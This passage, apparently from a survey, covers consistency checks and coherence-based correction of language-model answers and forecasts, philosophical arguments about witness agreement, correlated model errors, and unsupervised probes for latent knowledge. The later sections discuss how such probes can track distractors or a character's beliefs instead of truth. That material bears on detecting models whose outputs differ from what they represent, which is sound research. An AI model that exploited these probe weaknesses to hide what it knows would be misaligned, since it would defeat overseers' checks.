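An earlier paper, *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), applied a similar repair to true-or-false statements. The researchers asked a question-answering model called Macaw about 85 animals and plants, and combined its answers with 2,612 rules, such as "a dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a dog and a bird". They set a penalty for changing each answer, based on the model's confidence in it, and a penalty for breaking each rule. A *MaxSAT solver*, a program that finds the true-or-false assignment with the smallest total penalty, then revised the answers.

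For example, Macaw's answers included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", which the rules don't allow together. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate".

The share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that are accepted. When the system also gave Macaw relevant earlier answers before each new question, F1 reached 86.6.

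Much of this improvement came from information that wasn't in the model's answers. Kassner and colleagues took the rules from public databases of common knowledge, filtered many of them by hand and tuned the penalties on 1,072 labelled facts. Macaw also mostly erred by accepting false statements, such as that a poodle is a bathroom, and rules about what can't both be true are good at removing such errors. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The scoring also favoured answers that followed the rules, because Kassner and colleagues labelled only some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules.

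The solver also made mistakes. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed that answer. Rats catch mice and have tails, and the rules counted each fact as weak evidence that a rat is a cat. Together, this weak evidence outweighed a strong rule against that conclusion. Adding up penalties treats these clues as independent, although having a tail and catching mice are both common among small mammals.

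In a brief test of adding a little ground truth, a person corrected all of the system's false beliefs, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, the corrections had raised F1 and consistency by two points each, not counting their direct effect.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes ConCoRD, a later system that replaces handwritten rules with a second model's estimates of which answers entail or contradict one another. A MaxSAT solver then looks for the best combination of answers, multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) of each answer it accepts and a score for each relation. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, the method used above to break the tie between rivers, so ConCoRD also treats the answering model's errors as independent. The estimated relations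 can be wrong too, and a false "contradiction" can make the solver discard a true answer. In Wu and Last's tests, models trained to recognise entailment and contradiction broke one transitivity rule in at least 12% of cases.

### Correcting probabilities

Projecting incoherent probabilities onto the nearest coherent forecast always lowers the total squared error, but it may worsen the forecast that someone cares about. For example, it changes 0.7 for A and 0.5 for "not A" to 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the forecast for A worse if A happens.

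The same can be true on average over many such forecasts. If the correct probability of A is t, a forecast f has an expected squared error of

(f − t)² + t(1 − t)

Let t be the true probability of A. Lowering the forecast for A from 0.7 to 0.6 improves it only if t is below 0.65. Lowering the forecast for "not A" from 0.5 to 0.4 improves it only if t is above 0.55. Both forecasts improve only when t is between 0.55 and 0.65. Outside that range, one improves and the other gets worse.

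Projection divides the correction equally because it treats the two forecasts as equally reliable. If the examiner knew that the typical squared error of the forecast for "not A" was four times that of the forecast for A, it would make sense to move the forecast for "not A" by 0.16 and the forecast for A by only 0.04, giving 0.66 and 0.34. Repeating the questions shows how noisy each forecast is, but not how biased. There is also no general rule about whether to trust a direct answer or one that combines several replies, because which kind was less accurate depended on the model in Potash's tests.

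Paleka and colleagues tested automatic correction with ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the system generates related questions, asks a language model for a forecast on each, and finds the coherent forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the original ones. It then reports the corrected forecast for the question it was asked. For a pair of paraphrases, the corrected forecast is the average of the two original forecasts in log-odds.

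Correcting answers with ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster would answer the first two questions with about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ because it corrects the first answer against 0.6 and the second against 0.7. Repeating the process on its own output brings the answers closer together, but each round multiplies the cost. Paleka and colleagues estimated that using all ten of their checks would cost about $0.02 a question with one round and $2,500 with four.

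They therefore tried only a few checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The table gives average violations by the arbitrage measure on questions from news articles, before correction and after four rounds. Lower is better.

| | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
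| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence check | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| "And" check | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional check | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Chained conditional check | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

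Each correction reduced violations of the checks it used, but had mixed effects on other checks and on forecast accuracy. Correcting for negation cut violations of the negation check by almost 90%, but more than doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for paraphrase or expected evidence improved accuracy slightly. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method didn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on the other checks.

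In these four cases, accuracy improved when violations across all ten checks fell and worsened when they rose. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this one would make sense, because a correction that removes one contradiction by creating others has probably changed the wrong number.

### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

A forecaster's reasons may show which of two conflicting forecasts to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate with a stated 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection sets both to 45%. If the correct chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and projection makes it wrong. Yuan and colleagues point out that the two forecasts may rest on different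 evidence, such as party politics for one and opinion polls for the other, so someone who reads both sets of reasons could do better than averaging the forecasts.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, which draws on prediction markets and public data. GPT-5.1 searched the web and made the original forecasts. For each question, another language model wrote related ones, including its opposite, a set of alternative outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 1, and a series of events in which each implies the next. The researchers checked 150 sets of these questions by hand and found no faulty relations.

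They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, as a *reconciler*. It reads all the forecasts in a group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and gives a new probability for each question. The training weighted three goals about equally: a low Brier score on past questions with known outcomes, few coherence violations, and small changes from the original forecasts.

The table compares the reconciler with other methods and with altered versions of itself. Each figure is a percentage change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The middle column of figures covers probabilities that should add up to 1, and the last covers events that imply one another.

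| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciler | −9.3 | −86 | −83 |
| Reconciler trained without a penalty for incoherence | −9.7 | −52 | −37 |
| Reconciler given ten runs of one question, no related questions | −8.9 | −58 | −50 |
| Reconciler without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7 | −82 | −79 |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6 | −42 | −53 |
| GPT-5.1 as an untrained reconciler | −5.8 | −18 | −2 |
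| Projection | −2.8 | −100 | −100 |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent, without the reasoning | +4.0 | −100 | −100 |

The reconciler learned from resolved outcomes, so coherence alone didn't produce its 9.3% improvement and may not have contributed much to it. Removing the penalty for incoherence, or replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same one, made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The reconciler's lead over a simple average of ten runs could also be due to chance (p = 0.21), though the reconciler was clearly more coherent.

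The reasoning mattered much more. Without it, the trained reconciler did no better than projection, which needs no training. When GPT-5.1 was told to make its forecasts perfectly coherent, it did, but they became less accurate. Given the reasoning without that instruction, it made them more accurate but left most of the incoherence.

Projection's 2.8% gain was not guaranteed either. Projection could not increase the total squared error over any group of related questions, but the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions, and any of those forecasts could have become worse.

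Yuan and colleagues' scores also show that one side of a contradiction can be less reliable than the other. GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152, but its forecasts for the opposite questions scored 0.176. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on both, because an error of 0.2 on A is also an error of 0.2 on "not A". When GPT-5.1's two forecasts conflicted, the one for the opposite question was therefore worse on average, and an examiner who knew this could give it less weight. If GPT-4o-mini has the same weakness, that would help explain why ArbitrageForecaster lost accuracy when it corrected for negation. But finding the weakness in GPT-5.1 required known outcomes, because the contradictions look the same whichever forecast is worse.

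## When agreement among claims is evidence of truth

An examiner who finds no contradictions in a set of answers still has to decide how far to believe it. Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades, often using the example of unreliable witnesses who tell the same story. Claims about unrelated subjects can be consistent, but most philosophers call a set of claims coherent only if the claims support one another, so that each becomes more probable if the others are true.

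### Beliefs that support one another

*Coherentism* is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Most of its modern defenders apply coherence only to justification and reject the coherence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains how coherentism offers a way out of a regress. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason needs another, the chain must go on forever, run in a circle or stop at something that needs no reason. Foundationalists say that it stops, while coherentists deny that there is a chain because we justify a whole system of beliefs rather than individual beliefs.

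One objection is that a perfectly coherent system can have no connection to the world. Another is that many coherent systems contradict one another, so coherence can't show which is true. Both objections apply to comparisons, since every possible ranking of thirty rivers is free of cycles, including the ranking by fame, but only one is true.

Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that come from perception or memory. Laurence BonJour, for example, relied on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to us without our inferring them. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that such beliefs need some credibility of their own before their agreement can count as evidence, but BonJour argued in 1985 that they don't.

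### Lewis's witnesses

Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence, but together they can make the story almost certain, because there are so many false stories the witnesses could have told that they would be unlikely to choose the same one by chance. Lewis still insisted that each report needs some credibility, however slight, since the parts of a novel can fit together without giving us any reason to think the events happened. BonJour replied that Lewis's example doesn't need this assumption. He argued that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if we know they are all habitual liars.

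Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses the dispute using a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A witness accuses Smith with probability 0.3 if Smith is guilty and 0.7/9, or about 0.078, if Smith is innocent. Each accusation therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of these probabilities, about 3.9.

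The odds that Smith is guilty start at 1 to 9. One accusation raises them to 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. A second independent accusation raises the probability to 62%, and a third to 86%. BonJour was right that the witnesses can be wrong more often than not. But an accusation raises the odds only if the witness names the culprit more often than chance, which here is one time in ten. If the witnesses are liars who name the culprit only 5% of the time, two matching accusations lower the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to about 2%.

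The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of possible answers. Van Cleve points out in *Why Coherence Is not Enough* that a formula by George Boole allows for only two, true and false. Under that formula, two witnesses who are each right 60% of the time have a 69% chance of being right when they agree, and agreement lowers the probability if each is right less than half the time. With a hundred suspects instead of ten, an accusation made by two witnesses who are each right 30% of the time would have a 95% chance of being true. Agreement on a yes-or-no comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement on a name or a number.

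### Witnesses with no credibility

The dispute between Lewis and BonJour has a mathematical answer if we state their assumptions exactly. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true.

- *Conditional independence:* once we know whether A is true, one report doesn't change the probability of the other.
- *No individual credibility:* P(A given E₁) = P(A given E₂) = P(A).

If E₁ alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, then the witness is equally likely to make that report whether A is true or false. The same goes for E₂. Because the reports are conditionally independent, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities, so it is also the same whether A is true or false. Therefore, P(A given E₁ and E₂) = P(A). Adding more such witnesses doesn't change this result. Roche notes that if twenty witnesses with no credibility all accuse Smith,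 the probability of guilt stays at 10%.

This seems wrong to many people, perhaps because, as Roche describes, they picture witnesses who are as likely to tell the truth as to lie. But with ten suspects, such a witness names the culprit half the time, which is far better than chance. A witness with no credibility would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Roche suggests that BonJour may have meant that we don't know whether the witnesses are truthful, and so give them even odds, rather than that they have no credibility. On that reading BonJour's claim is correct, but an examiner who gives a system even odds of knowing the answer has already assumed that it is quite credible.

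Michael Huemer published a version of this proof in 1997 but later decided that it doesn't refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer says that coherentists can reject conditional independence. They only need the second witness to be more likely to agree with the first if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two witnesses each say "yes" half the time whether or not A is true, but they always agree when A is true and always disagree when it is false. Two reports of "yes" then prove A, even though either report alone is no evidence for it.

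Two reports of "no" would also prove A. To avoid this result, Huemer redefines a lack of individual credibility. A report has none if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness doesn't make the same report. But then hearing the first witness raises the probability of A before the second one speaks, because the second may agree, which would raise it, or not, which would leave it at its original value. A follower of Lewis could say that this is still individual credibility. Huemer concludes that probability theory alone doesn't refute coherentism, but he still finds the view implausible.

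### Copied reports and shared mistakes

BonJour and Lewis both required independent witnesses, and the calculation is very sensitive to that independence. The table assumes that each witness names the culprit 30% of the time, except in the last row.

| Evidence against Smith | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|
| One accusation | 30% |
| Two, independent | 62% |
| Two, with a 10% chance that the second witness copied | 48% |
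| Two, with a 50% chance that the second witness copied | 34% |
| Two, the second certainly copied | 30% |
| Two, where all mistaken witnesses name the same innocent suspect | 16% |
| Two, from witnesses who guess at random | 10% |

A copied report adds no evidence, and even a small chance of copying removes much of the benefit of agreement. In the row with 16%, nobody copies, but one innocent suspect looks like the culprit and every mistaken witness names that person. Two witnesses are both right 9% of the time and both wrong 49% of the time, and they agree in either case, so an examiner who hears them agree should trust them less than a single witness.

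These witnesses err independently, in that one being wrong doesn't affect whether the other is, but their wrong answers still coincide. When a question has more than two possible answers, the examiner also needs to know how often wrong answers match. If each witness is right with probability p, agreement is good evidence only if mistaken witnesses match less than p/(1 − p) of the time, or about 43% when p = 0.3. If p is above one half, agreement always helps in this model.

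### Does a longer story become less likely?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that greater coherence can make a set of beliefs less likely to be true. Adding a detail that explains the rest can often make a story more coherent, but each added detail could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with reports about an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two alone, but they can't be more probable, because whenever all three are true, the first two are also true.

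Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this leaves out the reports. We know that Rick said "penguin", so we should compare the probability of the three claims given all three reports with the probability of the two claims given two reports. For example, suppose that before anyone speaks, Tweety has a 1% chance of being a penguin, a 1% chance of being another flightless bird, a 49% chance of being a bird that flies and a 49% chance of being a flightless animal that isn't a bird. Suppose also that each source is independently ten times as likely to make its report if the report is true as if it is false.

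| | Before any reports | After the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird and can't fly (Jane and Carl) | 2% | 17% |
| Tweety is a bird, can't fly and is a penguin (Jane, Carl and Rick) | 1% | 48% |

Rick's report adds a claim that might be false, but it is also evidence for Jane's and Carl's claims. Asking a system an extra question helps an examiner in the same way only if the new answer is evidence in its own right. If the system made up the penguin to reconcile its earlier answers, Klein and Warfield's argument fully applies.

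### The impossibility theorems

Lewis's example suggests the more ambitious idea of measuring how coherent a set of claims is and treating the more coherent of two sets as more likely to be true. Philosophers have proposed many measures. One divides P(A and B) by P(A or B), so it equals 1 whenever two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides P(A and B) by P(A) × P(B), so it gives more weight to agreement on something improbable. If two witnesses agree on a claim that had a 10% chance of being true, this measure equals 10.

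Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved that no measure of this kind can do the job. Suppose that two witnesses make the same claim, which had probability h beforehand. Each witness is reliable with probability r, and then always tells the truth. An unreliable witness makes the claim with probability h, whether or not it is true. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

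(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

The witnesses in the crime example fit this model. A witness who knows the culprit with probability 2/9 and otherwise picks one of the ten names at random is right 30% of the time, and the formula again gives 62%. The next table compares agreement on a claim that started at 10% with agreement on one that started at 30%.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Claim that started at 10% | Claim that started at 30% |
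|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 37% |
| 60% | 97% | 94% |

Shogenji's measure rates agreement on the less probable claim as more coherent. Given the agreement, that claim is more likely to be true than the other if the witnesses are probably reliable, but less likely if they probably aren't. A measure that ranked the two cases the other way would fail when the witnesses are probably reliable. Olsson showed that any measure whose value depends on the claim's prior probability fails for some probability that the witnesses are reliable. A measure that always gives 1 avoids this failure only because it doesn't distinguish between any of these cases.

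The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each report raises the probability of what it says.
- The reports are conditionally independent.
- The degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations, and not on who made them.
- In a fair comparison, the witnesses are equally likely to be reliable, but the claims can have different probabilities beforehand.

*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) keeps the first three assumptions but makes the comparison stricter. In its example, each of two sets of three claims has a 5% chance beforehand of being entirely true. A source's reliability is 0.9 if it is a tenth as likely to make a false report as a true one, and 0.5 if it is half as likely.

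| | Exactly one false | Exactly two false | All false | All true, given reports with reliability 0.9 | All true, given reports with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set 2 | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

If the sources are reliable, two false reports together are rare, so the main risk is a single false claim. That is less likely in set 2, which makes set 2 more likely to be true. If the sources are unreliable, set 2's high chance of two false claims matters more, and the other set is more likely to be true. So whichever set we call more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

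Both theorems allow agreement to be evidence. Under the same assumptions, two witnesses who agree are always more credible than one. The theorems rule out a universal score that ranks sets of claims by their chance of being true regardless of how reliable the sources are. An examiner comparing two systems by the internal coherence of their answers would face the same obstacle.

### Replies to the theorems

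Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. They suggest a partial ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared. Olsson objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from their example, because a measure could also assign the two sets equal coherence.

Huemer questions three of the assumptions, beginning with conditional independence. He also doubts that coherence depends only on content, because one witness who repeats a story and two witnesses who tell it independently make the same claims, but only the second case is impressive. Finally, he argues that in a fair comparison each claim in one set should have the same prior probability as its counterpart in the other, and says that the theorem no longer follows if we require this.

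That requirement does exclude Bovens and Hartmann's example, and no other example with three claims can replace it. With four claims, though, which of two sets is more likely to be entirely true can still depend on reliability. Suppose that in both sets every claim has a prior probability of 40% and all four are true with probability 5%. In the first set, the chances of exactly one, two, three and four false claims are 20%, 5%, 70% and 0%. In the second, they are 11%, 53%, 1% and 30%. By Bovens and Hartmann's formula, the second set is more likely to be entirely true at a reliability of 0.9 (75% against 70%), and slightly less likely at 0.5 (19.4% against 20.0%).

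One could hold still more things equal, but Olsson warns in the Stanford entry that this could make coherence a sign of truth by definition. He also describes a more modest defence based on computer simulations by Staffan Angere. For almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases. Coherence can therefore be a useful rule of thumb despite the exceptions, provided that the simulated cases resemble the ones we care about.

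### What a transitive result adds

The same reasoning applies to comparisons. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and a system gets each of the three comparisons right independently with probability 0.8.

| Answers | Probability | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | No |
| Only A–B or only B–C wrong | 25.6% | No |
| Only A–C wrong | 12.8% | Yes |
| Only A–B or only B–C right | 6.4% | No |
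| Only A–C right | 3.2% | Yes |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | No |

The three answers form a cycle 16% of the time. When they don't, the chance that all three are right rises from 51% to 61% (0.512/0.84). On average, 84% of the answers are right when there is no cycle and 60% when there is one.

The absence of cycles is more informative when there are more items. With six items, the same system produces no cycles only 14% of the time. When that happens, the chance that all 15 answers are right rises from 3.5% to 26%, and average accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

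Lewis's condition applies here too. If the system tosses a coin for each answer, a transitive result raises the chance that all three are right from 12.5% to 16.7%, but only because it rules out some sets of answers that contain an error. It raises the chance that all three are wrong by the same amount, and each answer is still right only half the time. If the system is right only 20% of the time, average accuracy is 16% when the answers don't form a cycle and 40% when they do.

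If all three answers come from a single score, such as fame, a cycle can't occur, so a transitive result is no evidence that the score is right.

The examiner may not know which kind of system produced the answers. Suppose that, before the test, a system is equally likely to be 80% accurate with independent errors or to read every answer off one score. If it ranks six items without a cycle, the chance that it uses one score rises to 88%, because a system with independent errors would usually have produced a cycle. A long run of results without cycles is therefore a reason to doubt that the errors are independent. The score might be the true lengths, but other evidence is needed to tell.

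### How independent AI answers are

Even a model's replies from separate sessions can share a mistake, because the same training produced them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if a model gives the same wrong answer when asked a question many times. As models got larger, they made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more so. The share of errors that repetition can expose therefore shrank. The paper tested four types of detection method, and all of them had serious trouble with self-consistent errors.

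The same study found that different models often make different self-consistent errors. Its proposed detector therefore combines the internal activity of the model that answered with that of a separate model, which improved detection in three model families. A second model may thus provide more evidence about whether an answer is true, though that evidence is not necessarily independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used hundreds of models from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for two Llama models, one of which was built on the other. It was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection and were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. Models tended to agree more in their errors when they were more accurate or shared a developer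 or other characteristics.

The link between accuracy and shared errors doesn't prove that better models reason more alike. When two accurate models are both wrong, it is mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible. Some of their shared "errors" may also be correct answers marked wrong by a faulty answer key. In either case, an examiner weighing agreement between two strong models can't assume that their wrong answers are scattered at random.

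In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Voting should have worked very well if the errors had been independent, since 15 independent judges who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions reach the right majority verdict 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their votes didn't show which one.

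These studies compare answers to the same question, whereas a consistency check compares answers to different but related questions. A model that repeats an error when asked the same question again can make different errors on related questions. For instance, Potash's two ways of obtaining a probability often gave different results, although most of GPT-6.1 Sol's error was common to both. The independence of the errors depends on the questions as well as the model, so an examiner would have to measure it on similar questions with known answers.

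### Training on contradictory mathematics

Lewis's argument depends on false stories varying while the truth stays the same. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether something similar happens during training. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

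Krestnikov measured a model's preference by dividing the probability it gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with only the wrong one that appeared in training would be misleading, because a model that can't predict a random error spreads its probability over many possible errors. By that comparison, the correct solution scored 77.6% in the largest of the main models, which had 86 million parameters.

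With all possible errors included, the same model gave the correct solution 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the coherent false rule. The second figure was slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter. Among solutions of equal length, it was 49.3%. So the model modestly preferred truth to random errors but did not prefer it to a coherent falsehood. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of problems, showed the same contrast, with 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against the false rule.

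The smaller models didn't clearly prefer the truth even over random errors. At 26 million parameters the score was 44.1%, partly because small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training. But on a separate set of problems, models with 12 million parameters already showed the preference.

Coherence favored the false solutions when they outnumbered the correct ones. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text showed no preference for the original.

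The models also wrote their own solutions to new problems. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. Part of this gap may arise because random errors are spread over many different answers, like the reports of Lewis's false witnesses. A model that writes its most probable answer can be right even if the wrong answers together are more probable, as long as no single wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.

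Krestnikov expected models to favour whichever set of solutions was easier to compress, but withdrew the claim after two experiments designed to show this failed. In an exception to the main result, models favoured the correct solution, at 55.6%, over a perfectly consistent false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov doesn't know why. Krestnikov also makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from text whose errors are neither purely random nor the product of a single rule.

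## Selecting and training for coherence

Some methods search for the most coherent set of answers and treat it as true, instead of checking a system's answers for contradictions. Many conflicting sets can be equally coherent, so these methods need another criterion to choose among them, and they are only as reliable as that criterion.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for true answers in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A simple formula called a *probe* converts the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. Before applying the probe, the researchers subtract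 the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just distinguish the statements by their last word.

Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements. Training adjusts the probe, but not the model, to minimise the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is the familiar negation check, which a probe could satisfy by answering 0.5 to everything. The right-hand term adds 0.25 to the loss in that case, but it would be zero if the probe gave both statements a probability of 0. The sum of the two terms is zero only when the probe gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

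Averaged over five models and ten collections of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one label, and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put absurd questions and answers at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers saw similar behaviour when the opening answers were correct, so the strange prompt may have disrupted the model's output, and the result doesn't establish that the model represented the correct answers as true while giving wrong ones.

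The loss doesn't determine which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that does the opposite. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires known answers. They also describe a way to identify the false group without known answers. If the probe separates true statements from false ones, then two statements in opposite groups can't both be true, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that the probe puts this combined statement in is the false one, provided that the model handles "and" correctly.

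### Rankings without labels

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, extended the method to rankings. One version follows Burns and colleagues closely and asks about pairs. In the others, the model reads a sentence about each item separately, such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank, and the probe gives the item a score s. One of their losses for a pair of items simplifies to

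max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|)

where m is the smallest gap that counts as a clear difference. The loss is zero whenever the two scores are at least m apart, whichever is higher. Because each item has a single score, the ranking can't contain a cycle, and transitivity doesn't help to choose between rankings. The probe finds some direction in the activations that spreads the items out. For countries that might be size, but it might also be fame.

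The version that worked best compares each pair's distances from a third item. Another processes the whole list at once and encourages a different rank for every item. With two small models of 100 to 124 million parameters, the probes generally ranked items better than prompting did. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller.

Stoehr and colleagues counted a ranking and its exact reverse as equally good, because the method can't distinguish them. Scoring every ranking in its better direction makes the pairwise accuracies look high, since even a random ranking of four items then gets 69% of its pairs right on average. The test with "and" can't determine the direction here, because the probe scores items, not statements. One known comparison between two items far apart in the ranking would usually be enough to determine it.

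### Other features that satisfy the same rule

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the rule proposed by Burns and colleagues, who had expected few features other than truth to do so. For example, h could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h then has a loss of zero, because the two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is 0. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, for a symmetrical version of the loss, one can convert any imperfect probe into one that follows any other feature without changing its loss.

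These proofs don't show that training will find such a probe. A simple probe can only use features that the activations represent in a suitable form, and truth might be the most prominent of those. So Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to see which one the method would find.

Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, whether film reviews were positive, and ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed", at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. In many training runs, the probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have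 been tracking an opinion, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the answer repeated Alice's word.

That explanation is harder to apply to another experiment, in which the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her answer to the question. Almost half of the probes did well on other topics but gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, a systematic error that the negation rule couldn't detect.

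The negation rule was also probably not responsible for the method's successes. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy, almost as good as their main result, without using the rule, by splitting the statements along the direction in which the paired activations differed most. Farquhar and colleagues found that this calculation's predictions agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Both methods seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent once the statements are in contrasting pairs.

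Adding more rules, such as transitivity or the laws for "and" and "or", should exclude arbitrary features like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude features that represent people's beliefs. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can obey the same rules as knowledge. Burns had suggested that so few features would satisfy the rules that researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

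Stoehr and colleagues reply that the objection matters less for their purposes, because they mainly want good rankings and can test for them on held-out lists. That is reasonable for country sizes, but the test requires known answers, which someone examining harder questions lacks.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a much stronger criterion. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false and gives the whole set a score:

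α × Σ log P(label i, given claim i and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

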